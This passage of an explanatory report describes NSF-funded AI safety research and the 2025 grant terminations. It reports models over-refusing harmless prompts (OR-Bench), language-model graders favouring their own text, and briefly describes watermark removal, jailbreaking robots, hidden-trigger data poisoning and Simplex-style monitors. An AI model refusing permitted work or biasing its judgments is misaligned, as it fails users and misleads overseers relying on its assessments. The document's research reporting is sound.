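where π is the unknown share of new things. The difficulty is that nobody has marked which images belong to which part. The project had one strand for stored collections of wild data, one for data that arrive continuously, and one for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Li and Zhu gave examples of failures and a research plan at the meeting, but no detection rates.

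Detection rates need careful reading because unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the ordinary ones. Out of a million images, it would flag 950 unfamiliar ones and 49,950 ordinary ones, so about 98% of its alarms would be false. A car that braked at every false alarm would endanger the traffic behind it.

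### Proofs and tests for language models

The UCLA and Illinois project had a formal half and an experimental half. The formal half covered neural network verification, in which a program tries to prove that a network's output satisfies a condition for every input in a region, not just the tested inputs.

A network with two neurons is enough to show the technique. Its input is a number x between −1 and 1. The first neuron receives x and the second receives −x, and each passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero (a ReLU). The network's output is 1.5 minus the sum of the two neurons' outputs, and the team wants to prove that the result is always positive.

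1. The program calculates a range for each neuron. Each can produce anything from 0 to 1.
2. It combines the ranges. If both neurons produced 1, the output would be −0.5, so the proof fails for now.
3. It splits the inputs into two cases. If x is negative, the first neuron produces 0, and the output is at least 0.5. If x is positive, the second neuron produces 0, and the output is again at least 0.5.

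Both cases are safe, which completes the proof. Step 2 failed only because the program did not account for the two neurons never being active together. Mathematicians call this splitting "branch and bound". Real verifiers use tighter bounds than these simple ranges and split less often, but in the worst case each additional neuron doubles the number of cases.

In *Formal and Empirical Robustness of Control Systems and LLMs*, Hsieh, Zhang and Chang (2025) presented Alpha-Beta-CROWN, a verification toolbox that won the field's international competition every year from 2021 to 2024. Three of those wins came before SLES or in the year it started, so the toolbox predates the program. The investigators credited the NSF project with extending the toolbox to general functions, not only ReLU networks. A verifier for language models would need something like this extension, because they contain many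 operations that are not ReLUs, but the investigators named control systems as the application.

The experimental half dealt with language models in everyday use. Chatbots trained to refuse harmful requests also refuse harmless ones that sound similar, such as a request for a dark joke. The UCLA group helped build OR-Bench, a set of about 80,000 prompts that seem toxic but are not, with a smaller set of 1,000 hard cases and a comparison set of truly toxic prompts. Models that refused more of the toxic prompts also tended to refuse more of the safe ones, with a correlation of 0.878 between the two rates. Hsieh and colleagues concluded that most models achieve safety by refusing too much. A developer who reports only how many harmful requests a model refuses can therefore improve that number by making the model refuse more of everything.

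This finding is useful, but it is a different kind of evidence from a proof. The SLES call had treated fixed test sets as weak evidence of safety, and OR-Bench is a fixed test set. The correlation also describes only the models the group tested, and it doesn't show that a model has to refuse harmless requests to be safe.

NSF described Harvard's project as developing deployment methods with "solid theoretical assurances" that AI systems will not stray from their intended behavior. At the meeting, Hanlin Zhang presented a result showing that developers cannot guarantee a strong watermark in AI-generated text. A watermark is a statistical signal, such as a slight preference for certain words, that lets the developer recognize the text later. A weak watermark survives only a defined set of changes, while a strong one survives any removal attempt by an attacker with limited computing power, unless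 the attacker noticeably spoils the text.

In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) proved that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. The attacker must be able to judge how good an answer is, and to make small changes that often preserve its quality and can gradually lead to quite different good answers. The attacker doesn't need to preserve the meaning, and so could replace a watermarked student essay with any other essay that would get the same grade. They tested the argument on three published watermarking schemes for text. Average detection fell below the usual standard, which allows 5% false alarms, while text quality declined only slightly.

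The theorem does not rule out weak watermarks, which can still help a company keep AI-generated text out of its training data or catch a student who copies and pastes. Its assumptions may not hold for long technical documents, where small changes easily introduce mistakes. Zhang and colleagues expect the assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve, since a better model is also a better judge of quality. The paper dates from November 2023, about when the first SLES projects started, so the grant probably paid for little of the original work, though it may have supported the revision they published at a machine learning conference in 2024.

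The program excluded security research, but both language-model projects came close to it. Harvard's theorem is about an attacker, and the UCLA group also listed work on jailbreaking. Either NSF interpreted the exclusion narrowly, or the investigators presented some work that other grants had paid for.

### The workshop of February 2025

About 80 people took part in the Philadelphia meeting, six of them from NSF. The participant list included people from only two companies, IBM Research and the software verification company Galois, and nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. After three invited lectures and 21 short talks by grant holders, the participants split into four working groups on defining safety, designing for safety, analyzing safety, and attacks and defenses.

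The first group found no single definition. The workshop's report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), distinguishes three notions:

- Safety with respect to system states means that the system stays out of bad situations. A quadrotor doesn't hit the ceiling, or a car never exceeds the speed limit.
- Safety with respect to adversaries means that the system withstands deliberate interference, usually under stated assumptions about what the attacker can do.
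- Safety with respect to people means that the people affected can understand the system and its limits. Under this notion, a model that makes the right prediction for the wrong reason is unsafe.

A system can satisfy one notion of safety and fail another. The kitchen robot might never touch anyone but move so unpredictably that its owner stays out of the kitchen. The participants agreed that context also matters, because a robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in a frail person's home. This makes it hard to reuse a safety requirement in different settings.

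The design group criticized its own field. Much research on robust image recognition protects against tiny mathematical changes to pixels, while cars have to cope with rain, fog and altered road signs. Work on jailbreaks similarly relied on prompts that people had written by hand. In medicine, any new patient may differ from the training data, and the statistical methods used in clinical trials were not designed for models that developers retrain as new records come in.

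The analysis group discussed how much to demand of a guarantee. Formal verification covers the worst case but scales badly and can't handle most properties that depend on meaning. Statistical guarantees suit larger systems but can miss rare events and, as described above for conformal prediction, are unreliable when conditions change. Monitors can check a system in use but often have no correct answer to compare its output with. Some participants worried that designing a system for exaggerated worst cases could make it so cautious that it becomes less safe.

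The fourth group looked furthest ahead, considering attacks on AI agents that use software tools, on robots controlled by foundation models, and on groups of agents, where one agent might persuade the others of something false. It thought researchers had studied malicious instructions in prompts fairly well but had neglected manipulated training data, which could, for example, teach a robot to do something harmful when it detects a hidden signal.

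The resulting agenda calls for making safety a design goal from the start and for cooperation among people who study human use of AI, learning theorists, builders of foundation models, and specialists in formal methods. Its questions include how to write context-dependent requirements that a computer can check, how to measure uncertainty, how to audit systems in use, and what benchmarks would help. The participants didn't rank these questions or estimate what answering them would cost, so the agenda would have been a broad basis for another call for proposals but not much help in choosing among the proposals. It has very little on models that deceive their evaluators or pursue their own goals, which are among the main concerns of people who worry about advanced AI.

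### Whether the work suited robots better than chatbots

An obvious criticism of SLES is that it funded robot safety when language models were advancing fastest. The makeup of the first round and the meeting's program both support this criticism. Judging by the titles in the ASSET Center's agenda and the project descriptions, three of the 21 talks by grant holders were mainly about language or other generative models, or four counting Li's. The second round included at least one project entirely about language models. *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models* (Adams, 2024) reported an award to Han Zhao and Tong Zhang at Illinois for monitoring, improving and certifying foundation models.

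The UCLA and Illinois project is better evidence than the counts because its investigators worked on both kinds of system. They used proofs for control systems and benchmarks for language models. The reason, which the workshop's participants acknowledged, is that strong formal bounds on large language models are difficult to achieve in practice. The *SAFE AI Research Agenda* (2024) from Schmidt Sciences, a private funder of science, similarly states that researchers could guarantee simple properties of AI systems but not yet complex safety properties. The program's emphasis on rigorous guarantees therefore favored work on robots, even when researchers had no such preference.

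*Human–AI Safety* (2024) argues that control theory has a mature way to analyze what happens when a system and its user keep reacting to each other, and that generative AI lacks one. On this view, a conversation that gradually leads a user into a bad decision resembles a car drifting toward the edge of the road, and engineers could design systems to anticipate both.

How well this works depends on the method. Conformal prediction carries over fairly directly, since it needs only a score for each answer and a set of comparable examples. Li uses it in a separate project, funded by Schmidt Sciences, to attach confidence guarantees to the output of language models. This is difficult because a model generates its answer word by word and the number of possible answers is enormous. The assumption of exchangeability is also harder to justify, because users change what they ask once they learn what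 a model can do. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is hard because a model trained on much of the internet has no clear boundary between familiar and unfamiliar.

Simplex is the hardest to transfer. It has a simple, trusted program watch a powerful, untrusted model and take over when necessary. That structure is easy to copy, but the guarantee came from the 40 meters of stopping distance, and there is no comparable formula for a conversation. A chatbot's natural backup is to refuse, and OR-Bench indicates how often that would annoy people with harmless questions. An AI agent that can delete files or send payments would need a backup that takes over before the first irreversible step, so someone has to list those steps in advance. That is feasible for a payment system with a few commands, but much less so for an agent with free access to a computer.

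The criticism is therefore right about what SLES funded, but only partly right about the research's usefulness. The division between robots and language models was also becoming less clear by the time of the workshop, where one poster, by Alexander Robey, was about jailbreaking robots that a language model controls. A verified backup that keeps such a robot away from people is useful even if someone jailbreaks the language model.

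## Institutes and other grant programs for trustworthy AI

SLES was a small program for NSF. Its planned budget of $20 million is about what NSF gives a single National AI Research Institute over five years. NSF announced the institutes in October 2019 with six themes, including "Trustworthy AI". According to *Trustworthy AI* (2020), this theme emphasized reliability, explainability, privacy and fairness, so it was much broader than the later SLES solicitation.

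An institute usually brings several universities together around one subject, such as weather or education. NSF funded seven in 2020 and then announced $220 million for eleven more, according to Northeastern University's *Northeastern Part of New NSF Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*. AIVO, the hub that coordinates the institutes, counted 29 by the summer of 2025. Few of them focus mainly on trust in AI. The clearest example of one that does is at the University of Maryland.

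### TRAILS

University of Maryland (2023) announced the Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS) on May 4, 2023. Maryland leads it, with George Washington University, Morgan State University and Cornell University as partners. Its $20 million in funding comes from NSF and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. In NIST's announcement, the agency's director, Laurie Locascio, said that people had only a limited ability to measure how trustworthy an AI system is.

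The award is a cooperative agreement that runs from June 2023 to May 2028. Its abstract, in HigherGov's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, divides the research into four parts. One group of researchers involves the people an AI system affects in its design, and a second develops algorithms and tools that make systems more robust and easier to understand. A third uses methods from psychology to measure how people perceive AI systems and the systems' explanations. The fourth studies the rules for data and technology, and includes ethnographers who observe the institute itself to see how technical choices affect governance.

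TRAILS researchers began with the belief that there could be no trust or accountability in AI without "participation of diverse stakeholders". This belief is partly a value judgment, but it is also a prediction that researchers can examine.

### Two studies from TRAILS

*Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, by Magana Arango and Shilton, reviews 95 projects worldwide in which people outside the research team helped design, test or govern an AI system. Katie Shilton is one of the leaders of TRAILS, and the University of Maryland's *What Is Participatory Design in AI?* (2026) describes the review as work by her group there.

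The two researchers searched Google, Google Scholar and YouTube in English and Spanish for projects from 2017 to 2024, stopping when further results added no new region, method or theory. They recorded who ran each project, the ideas behind it and how people took part. Workshops and working groups were the most common method, at 14%, followed by interviews at 12%. For the 57 projects with enough detail, they also identified which steps of building an AI system participants took part in.

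North American and European projects made up 52% of the collection, while seven projects came from Africa and six from Latin America. These numbers can't be generalized to all participatory AI, because the researchers sought variety and searched in only two languages.

The review is most useful for distinguishing trust, an attitude people have, from trustworthiness, a property of the system. Inviting patients to a workshop about a hospital's risk software may make them trust it more even if nobody changes the software. If the software is unsafe, that trust is worse than distrust. Magana Arango and Shilton call the relationship between participation and trustworthiness "complex and unproven", and they conclude that participation alone will not always be enough. Their conclusion is more cautious than the claim TRAILS began with.

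The other study is an experiment on hiring, where many applicants now use a language model to improve their resumes and many employers use one to screen them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether a model favors its own writing. Several models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, produced new versions of 2,245 resumes that people had written before generative AI became common. Each model then acted as the recruiter and compared its own versions with the human ones and with those of other models.

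Most models preferred their own versions to the human ones, even when the researchers controlled for quality. The bias ranged from 67% to 82% across the major models. In comparisons between models, DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own resumes to Llama 3.3's by 69% and to GPT-4o's by 28%, while GPT-4o and Llama had no consistent preference.

These percentages are probably scores on which zero means no bias. Xu and colleagues describe 28% as a preference for a model's own version, but a model that chose its own version in only 28% of cases would prefer the other one. If the score is the share of cases in which a model chose its own version minus the share in which it chose the other, 67% means that it chose its own about five times out of six. The summary in TRAILS's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds* instead treats 67% to 82% as the share of cases in which a model chose its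 own version.

The researchers also simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer to write their resumes were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. The gap was largest in business jobs such as accounting and sales.

Xu and colleagues tried instructing the model to ignore where a resume came from and consider only its content. They also tried a majority vote between the main model and smaller models that are worse at recognizing their own text. These remedies reduced the bias against human writers by 17% to 63%. The hiring was simulated, and the effect could be smaller at a real employer, which may also have people read the resumes.

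The result is somewhat relevant to AI safety because developers use language models to grade other models' answers. A grader that favors its own style could give a bad answer a good mark. It is unclear whether TRAILS paid for the study. TRAILS describes Jiannan Xu, a doctoral student at Maryland, as an active researcher, but students can have several sources of funding.

### TRAILS after the 2025 terminations

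TRAILS looked vulnerable in the spring of 2025 because it had worked on bias and misinformation, two subjects of the grants NSF was ending, and had promised to recruit students from marginalized groups. The Diamondback (2025), the University of Maryland's student newspaper, reported that NSF had terminated at least 14 grants at the university by May 12. TRAILS kept its award. According to HigherGov, NSF had committed $17.2 million to it by September 10, 2025, up from $2.25 million at the start. If the full $20 million goes through this award, only $2.8 million remained to be committed, with more than two and a half years left.

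TRAILS did change how it described itself. At first it wanted to move AI from a practice driven by technological innovation to one based on ethics, human rights and the views of marginalized communities. In July 2025, it wanted a practice that "encourages tech innovation and competitiveness" through science focused on human rights and human flourishing (TRAILS, 2025). The new wording included innovation in the goal and omitted marginalized communities. TRAILS gave no reason for the change, but it was likely connected to the new priorities NSF had issued three months earlier. The change was not complete, since a TRAILS announcement in August 2026 still promised "a more diverse workforce" in public health.

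The research changed less, judging by the institute's seed grants, which are small awards to start new projects. The amounts below come from TRAILS announcements.

| Round | Projects | Size of each grant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | About $190,000 on average | Just over $1.5 million |
| Second | 5 | $115,000 to $150,000 | Between $575,000 and $750,000 |
| Third, July 2025 | 7 | $50,000 to $150,000 | Just over $750,000 |
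| Fourth, August 2026 | 5 | $40,000 to $160,000 | Just over $515,000 |

The total has fallen by about two thirds since the first round. Most of the drop came in the second round, which was before the 2024 election according to TRAILS's news listings, so the terminations can't explain that part. An institute may also spend more on new projects in its early years.

The 2025 grants paid for a tool that lets outsiders audit language models, a study of how families think about AI, and an analysis of how people used information from several sources, including language models, to decide whether to flee the Los Angeles wildfires. In 2026 the subjects included safer drones and how local governments apply broad AI principles. Evaluation is also receiving more emphasis. TRAILS's *Outreach* lists the future of work as the topic of the first annual conference and the evaluation of AI performance, risk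 and impact as the topic of the next, in March 2026.

TRAILS expects its teams to find other funders. One early seed project on mathematics teaching led to $4.5 million from private foundations, more than TRAILS spent on all four rounds. Foundations may be less interested in funding audits of language models.

### The National Deep Inference Fabric

Researchers who study the internals of a language model need to see the numbers that it calculates on the way to an answer, and to change them. A simple experiment of this kind has four steps:

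1. The researcher gives the model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and saves the numbers from every layer of the network.
2. The researcher gives it "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the model answers "Rome".
3. The researcher runs the second sentence again but replaces the numbers for "Colosseum" in one layer with those saved for "Eiffel Tower".
4. If the model now answers "Paris", that layer carried information about where the building is.

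A safety researcher could do the same with a request that a model refuses and a similar one it answers, to find where the refusal comes from.

Commercial chatbots don't give users access to these numbers. Open models do, because anyone can download them, but the largest are too big for most university laboratories. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A common type of AI chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a laboratory would need at least three just to store the model. The chips would also sit idle whenever the group was not running an experiment.

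The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a shared facility for such experiments. Northeastern University leads it, and it runs on DeltaAI, a cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Its software lets many researchers use the same large model at once. Commercial systems for running models are unsuitable because they don't expose the internal calculations. According to the abstract in HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, the necessary resources are impractical for a single institution.

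The project also includes a free software library that lets a researcher write an experiment, try it on a small model on their own computer, and then send the code to the shared facility to run on a large one. This makes the experiment easier for others to repeat. The project's third part is a training program with a network of 63 universities and colleges.

In May 2024, NSF announced $9 million over four years for NDIF. By August 12, 2025, NSF had committed $6.2 million, and the award was still active. It is unclear how many researchers use the facility, which models it offers, or whether NSF has released the remaining $2.8 million.

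When NSF announced the grant, its program director, Eleni Miltsakaki, said that NDIF fit President Biden's executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. NDIF is still easy to justify in other terms, because NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the summary of AI spending in its fiscal 2026 budget request, lists access to computing for researchers as one of three main priorities. The facility's more lasting limitation is that researchers can use it to look inside only open models, not those that companies keep to themselves.

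### ARIA

In July 2025, about three months after the terminations began, NSF awarded $20 million over five years to the AI Research Institute on Interaction for AI Assistants (ARIA), a new Brown-led institute for trustworthy AI assistants. It focuses on assistants for mental and behavioral health. Brown University (2025) promised systems capable of "trustworthy, sensitive and context-aware" interactions. The University of New Mexico's *UNM joins Brown University in national institute focused on intuitive, trustworthy AI* (2025) lists Carnegie Mellon, New York University, Berkeley, Dartmouth and Data & Society, a civil society organization in New York, among the other members.

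ARIA's director, Ellie Pavlick, told The Brown Daily Herald (2025) that mental health involves many of the hard problems that current AI can't handle. She also mentioned news stories about chatbots harming users' mental health. An assistant that talks to someone in a crisis has to notice what the person leaves unsaid, and a wrong answer can do serious damage. This is why the institute combines research on human and machine cognition. It held its launch meeting in November 2025, so it has had less than a year to produce results.

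The award shows that NSF was still funding trustworthy AI. NSF presented it as part of a $100 million investment in five new and continuing institutes and their hub, in support of the White House's AI Action Plan. Research on keeping users of a health product safe is compatible with a policy of promoting American AI, and it doesn't require comparing racial groups or examining political speech.

But ARIA is weaker evidence of what NSF would ask for today. NSF award numbers normally start with the fiscal year of the proposal, and ARIA's number, listed by the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health as 2433429, starts with 24. Brown therefore probably applied before October 2024, in response to a call from the previous administration. The new leadership approved the project but did not choose its topic. NSF's fiscal 2026 request did list explainability, robustness and reliable software among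 the AI research it would support. That text does not contain the words "fairness", "safety" or "trustworthy".

NSF also declined to continue some institutes. In 2025 it did not renew AI2ES, an institute led by the University of Oklahoma that worked on AI for weather and the oceans and had received about $20 million over five years. Its director, Amy McGovern, said in FedScoop's *An AI weather lab lost NSF funding* that this "destroys AI2ES", because seven universities would stop working together. NSF did not explain its decision, but said that further awards were possible if Congress provided the money. AI2ES had one more year to spend the rest of its grant.

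TRAILS will reach the same point in May 2028. NSF needs no special legal ground to let an institute's award expire, and the university would have no termination to challenge in court. For a large center that survived 2025, non-renewal may be a greater risk than termination.

### Fairness in AI and Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace

NSF also funded trustworthy AI through ordinary grants to smaller teams. In 2019 it started Fairness in AI, a program it funded jointly with Amazon. The grants supported research on detecting and reducing bias in AI systems, explaining their decisions, and making their benefits available to more people. Like SLES, the partnership was for a limited period, and its calls for proposals ended before 2025. A new program on this subject seems very unlikely under NSF's April 2025 priorities.

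Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace is an older and much broader program on cybersecurity and privacy. Most of its subjects, such as encryption and network security, need not involve AI, but it has also funded research on attacks against machine learning, the kind of security work that SLES excluded. NSF has since revised the program to put more emphasis on security, privacy and trust as separate aims. Its current budget and schedule are uncertain. The fiscal 2026 request still included research on "the interplay of AI and cybersecurity" among its priorities, so this work seems less likely to lose funding than research on fairness.

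### Which of this work is safety research

Under the narrow definition, a project must specify a harmful behavior and then prove or test whether a system avoids it. Each of these programs funded some work that meets this definition and some that meets only the broad one.

| Program | Safety research on the narrow definition | Only on the broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| TRAILS | Auditing language models, public tests for vulnerabilities, safer drones | Participation, AI literacy, copyright, local government |
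| NDIF | Experiments that look for the internal causes of a harmful behavior | Experiments on language, knowledge or reasoning in general |
| ARIA | Tests of whether an assistant gives dangerous advice | Empathy, personalization, research on human cognition |
| Fairness in AI | Little, unless unfair treatment counts as a specified harm | Most of the program |
| Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace | Attacks on AI systems and defenses against them | Privacy and public confidence in AI |

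The entries for ARIA are judgments based on its aims, since it has published little so far. The hiring experiment is also hard to classify. Xu and colleagues specified a harm, measured it and reduced it, which is how safety research works. But most people who use the narrow definition are thinking of injuries, disasters or loss of control, and would call a biased shortlist a fairness problem.

Of the 12 projects in the last two rounds of TRAILS seed grants, three fit the narrow definition of safety research fairly clearly: the auditing tool, the public tests and the drones. The wildfire study would be a fourth if it tested for dangerous evacuation advice. If the rest of the institute's research is similar, roughly a quarter to a third of it is safety research by that definition, or about $5 million to $7 million of the $20 million. That is less than half of what NSF and its partners planned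 to spend on SLES.

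## The grant terminations of April and May 2025

NSF published its new priorities on April 18, 2025, and began ending grants the same day. The statement that Panchanathan signed reads like a policy for choosing future projects. Only the questions and answers posted with it mention misinformation or terminations. NSF first said it was ending awards including but "not limited to" those on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and on misinformation, according to E&E News' *Science agency slashes research awards*. By the end of July, NSF had added environmental justice to the examples.

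NSF gave its own priorities as the reason for the terminations, which mattered because a court order barred it from ending active awards to comply with the president's executive orders. The same order had lifted a freeze that the administration tried to place on payments for existing NSF grants in January. Miller and Zimmer reported in *National Science Foundation terminates hundreds of active research awards* that NSF denied violating the order but declined to explain why the terminations were legal.

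In July 2026, NSF made a concession in a lawsuit by University of California researchers that made its priorities look less distinct from the president's orders. According to the *Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Combined Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), NSF and four other agencies admitted selecting grants that "expressed, or were presumed to express, viewpoints disfavored by the Administration". The admission includes executive orders among the places where the administration had identified those viewpoints.

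Researchers learned of the terminations through their universities. NSF emailed the university's research office and then changed the award's end date. The University of Minnesota lost six awards on the first day, according to its *NSF Award Terminations and Statement of Priorities*. NSF waived the short public report on outcomes for these awards, so taxpayers might never get a plain summary of what a project found, even if they had paid for most of it.

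### Counting the terminations

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting office, announced the first total on X that Friday. A spreadsheet from a few days later had higher numbers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education*. NSF released its own list in May. *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants*, a newsletter item from COSSA, an association of social science organizations, summarizes that list.

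Most other figures come from the Grant Witness database. Noam Ross, who runs a nonprofit for research software, and Scott Delaney, an epidemiologist at Harvard, started it in March 2025 to track medical research grants and added NSF grants in April. *Tidy Tuesday* (Thimons, 2025) analyzes a copy of the data from early May. *A crowdsourced database tracks US science grant cancellations* (Physics Today, 2025) gives the figures for late August, and *NSF grant data update* (Scott, 2026) gives the most recent total.

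| Date | Source | Terminated grants | Amount | What the amount measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 18, 2025 | DOGE | 402 | $233 million | Claimed savings |
| Days later | Nextgov/FCW | About 430 | $328 million | Apparently the full value |
| May 6, 2025 | Thimons | 1,041 | $613 million | Committed funding, not further defined |
| May 21, 2025 | COSSA | 1,752 | $1.4 billion | Apparently the full value |
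| August 29, 2025 | Physics Today | 1,552 | About $860 million | Money not yet spent |
| June 16, 2026 | Scott | Not given | $762 million | Money not yet spent when NSF first stopped the grant |

The number of terminated grants quadrupled between late April and May 21. NSF ended about 700 more on April 25, the day after Panchanathan resigned. It terminated more in May, including nearly 200 at Harvard, according to AERA's *NSF Continues Grant Terminations* (2025).

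The dollar amounts differ mainly because the sources measure different things. In the earlier example, NSF ends a $900,000 continuing grant in month sixteen, after committing $600,000, of which the university has spent $400,000. A list could count this grant as $900,000 (the full award), $500,000 (everything the university still expected) or $200,000 (the unspent part of what NSF had committed). DOGE's total averages about $580,000 per grant and the spreadsheet's about $760,000, so DOGE probably subtracted money that universities had already received, though it did not explain its method.

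Grant Witness defines a loss in the notes to its map as the unspent part of the committed money, which is $200,000 in the example, but its methods section describes it as the full expected budget minus spending, which gives $500,000. Its spending data come from a federal website that is one to two months behind and often underreports what NSF has paid. The delay and the underreporting both make the remaining money look larger than it is.

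Reinstatements explain much of the later decline. By June 30, 2025, NSF was restoring 114 awards at 45 institutions because of a court order. Its official list had also included more than 90 grants that it "terminated" after their end dates. Subtracting both groups from 1,752 leaves about 1,550, almost exactly the August count, but the match is partly coincidence because other grants were also being added to and removed from the database. In August, Grant Witness listed another 417 grants as "possibly reinstated". It lists a grant as fully reinstated only after it has proof that payments have resumed.

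Reinstated grants also distorted the totals. Once a university started spending again, the remaining balance shrank, which made the original loss look smaller. Grant Witness now records each grant's balance as of its first disruption. The fall from $860 million to $762 million therefore reflects a change in method as well as changes in the grants.

Both lists have gaps. Ross (2026) wrote in *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* that NSF had not updated its public list since June 2025. Suspensions are harder to find because an agency doesn't have to report them as final actions, even if they last indefinitely. Grant Witness learned of 18 suspended grants at Berkeley in April 2026 from news reports, not from federal data. It asks researchers to report suspensions, so one could easily go uncounted if nobody at the university talks to journalists or volunteers. The totals count awards, not projects,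 so a project shared by three universities can appear three times.

### Keywords from a Senate report

In October 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, released a report accusing NSF of politicizing science under President Biden. It identified 3,483 "questionable" projects that he said promoted DEI or "neo-Marxist" ideas, and it included the hundreds of search terms used to find them.

NSF told the court in 2026 that it had taken its keywords from this report. According to Higher Ed Dive, the agency ran them through an internal search tool and chose grants "using general criteria" instead of assessing each one. It then sent form letters without considering what the researchers would lose. Higher Ed Dive also reported that NSF used terms related to misinformation but did not list them for the court.

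Some of the Cruz terms are clearly about identity or politics, such as "desegregation", "hate speech" and "women and gender". Others are ordinary words, such as "historically", "institutional", "ally" and "traumatic". Several have a technical meaning in machine learning. For example, a team working on self-driving cars might write that biases in its sensor data make the car miss "minority" classes, meaning objects that are rare in the training images. That sentence matches two of the terms, though it has nothing to do with race or sex. Democrats on the House science committee found similar mistakes in Cruz's report, which treated "biodiversity" as a DEI term.

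It is unclear how many grants NSF ended because of accidental matches like these. NSF gave the court a list of the University of California grants it had selected by keyword, but not the keywords that matched each one. The search also can't have been the only filter. By early May, NSF had ended at most 30% of the projects on Cruz's list. Many of the others had probably finished already, but the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) still had thirteen active grants on the list on May 1, and NSF had ended only a "small number" of grants there.

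The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants' Cross Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) accepts, only for the purposes of the lawsuit, that the agencies used "search terms or other criteria" to find viewpoints that the administration "no longer wished to subsidize". The lawsuit covers University of California researchers, but NSF used form letters and gave the same reason elsewhere, so it probably selected grants at other universities in much the same way.

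This is also in some tension with NSF's statement to applicants in 2025 that it had no list of words to avoid. The statement was about new proposals and may have been true of them, but a researcher who relied on it would have been badly informed about how the agency had been reading existing grants.

### DOGE's lists

The court documents describe a search by the agency. According to internal emails, much of the pressure and some of the lists came from outside the agency's normal staff. Democracy Forward, a legal organization that often sues the administration, obtained the emails through a public records request, and FedScoop describes them in *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations*.

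DOGE's people arrived at NSF around April 14. They included Zachary Terrell, who was also on the DOGE team at the health department, and Luke Farritor, a former SpaceX intern. On April 16, NSF's chief operating officer, Karen Marrongelle, asked for the awards that the two men had identified, to make sure they were "on the termination list". The chief of staff, Brian Stone, replied that these were the awards they had picked "on day 1".

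So a termination list existed two days before NSF published the priorities that the grants supposedly no longer served. This doesn't prove that officials wrote the priorities to fit the list, because the president had issued his orders on diversity and free speech in January, and NSF had been reviewing awards for diversity-related words since February. But Terrell and Farritor chose awards on their first day, so nobody can have spent long reviewing those awards.

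The pace then increased. On April 22, an NSF official wrote that DOGE wanted to end one particular award "today" and asked whether to proceed. On April 23, Jason Bossie, who headed an office in the award management division, said that "our DOGE rep" had identified 500 awards. His colleagues were comparing them with 406 terminations NSF had already issued and with a list of 782 awards under review by "OD", presumably the Office of the Director. The roughly 700 terminations of April 25 probably came largely from the DOGE and OD lists.

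In a "quick scan" of the grants Terrell wanted to end, Marrongelle found many from programs that Congress had required NSF to run. For example, one law cited in a complaint that Democracy Forward (2025) published says that the director "shall" fund universities' efforts to recruit and retain students from underrepresented minorities in science. Such a law makes it harder to argue that its purpose had stopped being a priority, though it doesn't protect any particular grant, because NSF could fund a different project for the same purpose.

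Normally, NSF's program officers evaluate a grant that someone has questioned, and a separate division makes the final decision. Staff told Nextgov/FCW that DOGE was undermining this process and that they didn't know who was making the decisions. Their union said the program officers and grant officers in charge of the awards couldn't see what was happening.

The emails and NSF's statement to the court are compatible, but they do not show exactly how Terrell's lists relate to the keyword search. He may have used the agency's search tool, brought a list based on Cruz's report, or chosen some grants another way.

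### Lists from the White House and Florida

On May 19, 2025, Terrell wrote that the White House had "just sent me a list of misinformation related grants that should be terminated". He added that NSF had already worked on the subject, but he thought it had not yet ended these grants. The government blacked out the list before releasing the message, so outsiders can't check which projects were on it or what happened to them.

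The message became politically awkward when Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, told a House committee that the White House was not involved in "which proposals get funding" at NSF. Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, accused him of trying to mislead Congress. The White House replied that Kratsios had been speaking only for the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which he leads. It also defended DOGE's guidance on existing grants as a way to carry out the president's order against diversity programs.

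That reply contains no denial that someone in the White House sent the list. Kratsios's words can also be read as referring only to choosing new proposals, not to ending old grants. But a member of Congress who asked about White House influence on NSF would have wanted to know about both.

Florida's governor's office also contributed names through its adviser Eric Soskin, who sent a table of grants to the Department of Homeland Security on May 16. The table reached Terrell, who forwarded it to NSF with the instruction "let's cancel" for any grants that were still active. NSF found that it had already ended ten of the twelve NSF awards in the table. It is unclear whether NSF then ended the other two.

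### The administration's reasons

NSF said it had to spend taxpayers' money efficiently and review its priorities regularly within the policies of Congress and the administration. It also argued that research on combating misinformation could help officials restrict Americans' lawful speech. The worry is that a tool for finding false claims on social media has to rely on someone's judgment about what is false, and a government that paid for the tool might use it against critics.

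The U.S. Department of Justice has since argued more broadly that every new president brings new priorities, and that recipients learn from the terms of their grants that funding may end if priorities change. It also argues that refusing to fund a viewpoint is different from forbidding it, because a researcher who loses a grant remains free to do the work with other money. Finally, it contends that Congress doesn't require an agency to continue any particular grant when it gives the agency money for grants in general.

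The argument about subsidies is the strongest of these, since nobody thinks NSF must fund every point of view equally, and it rejects most proposals anyway. The University of California researchers object that ending a grant for its perceived viewpoint, after the agency awarded it on scientific merit, punishes the researcher for an opinion. An appeals court largely agreed with them on this point in May 2026, and the government has asked the Supreme Court to review the decision.

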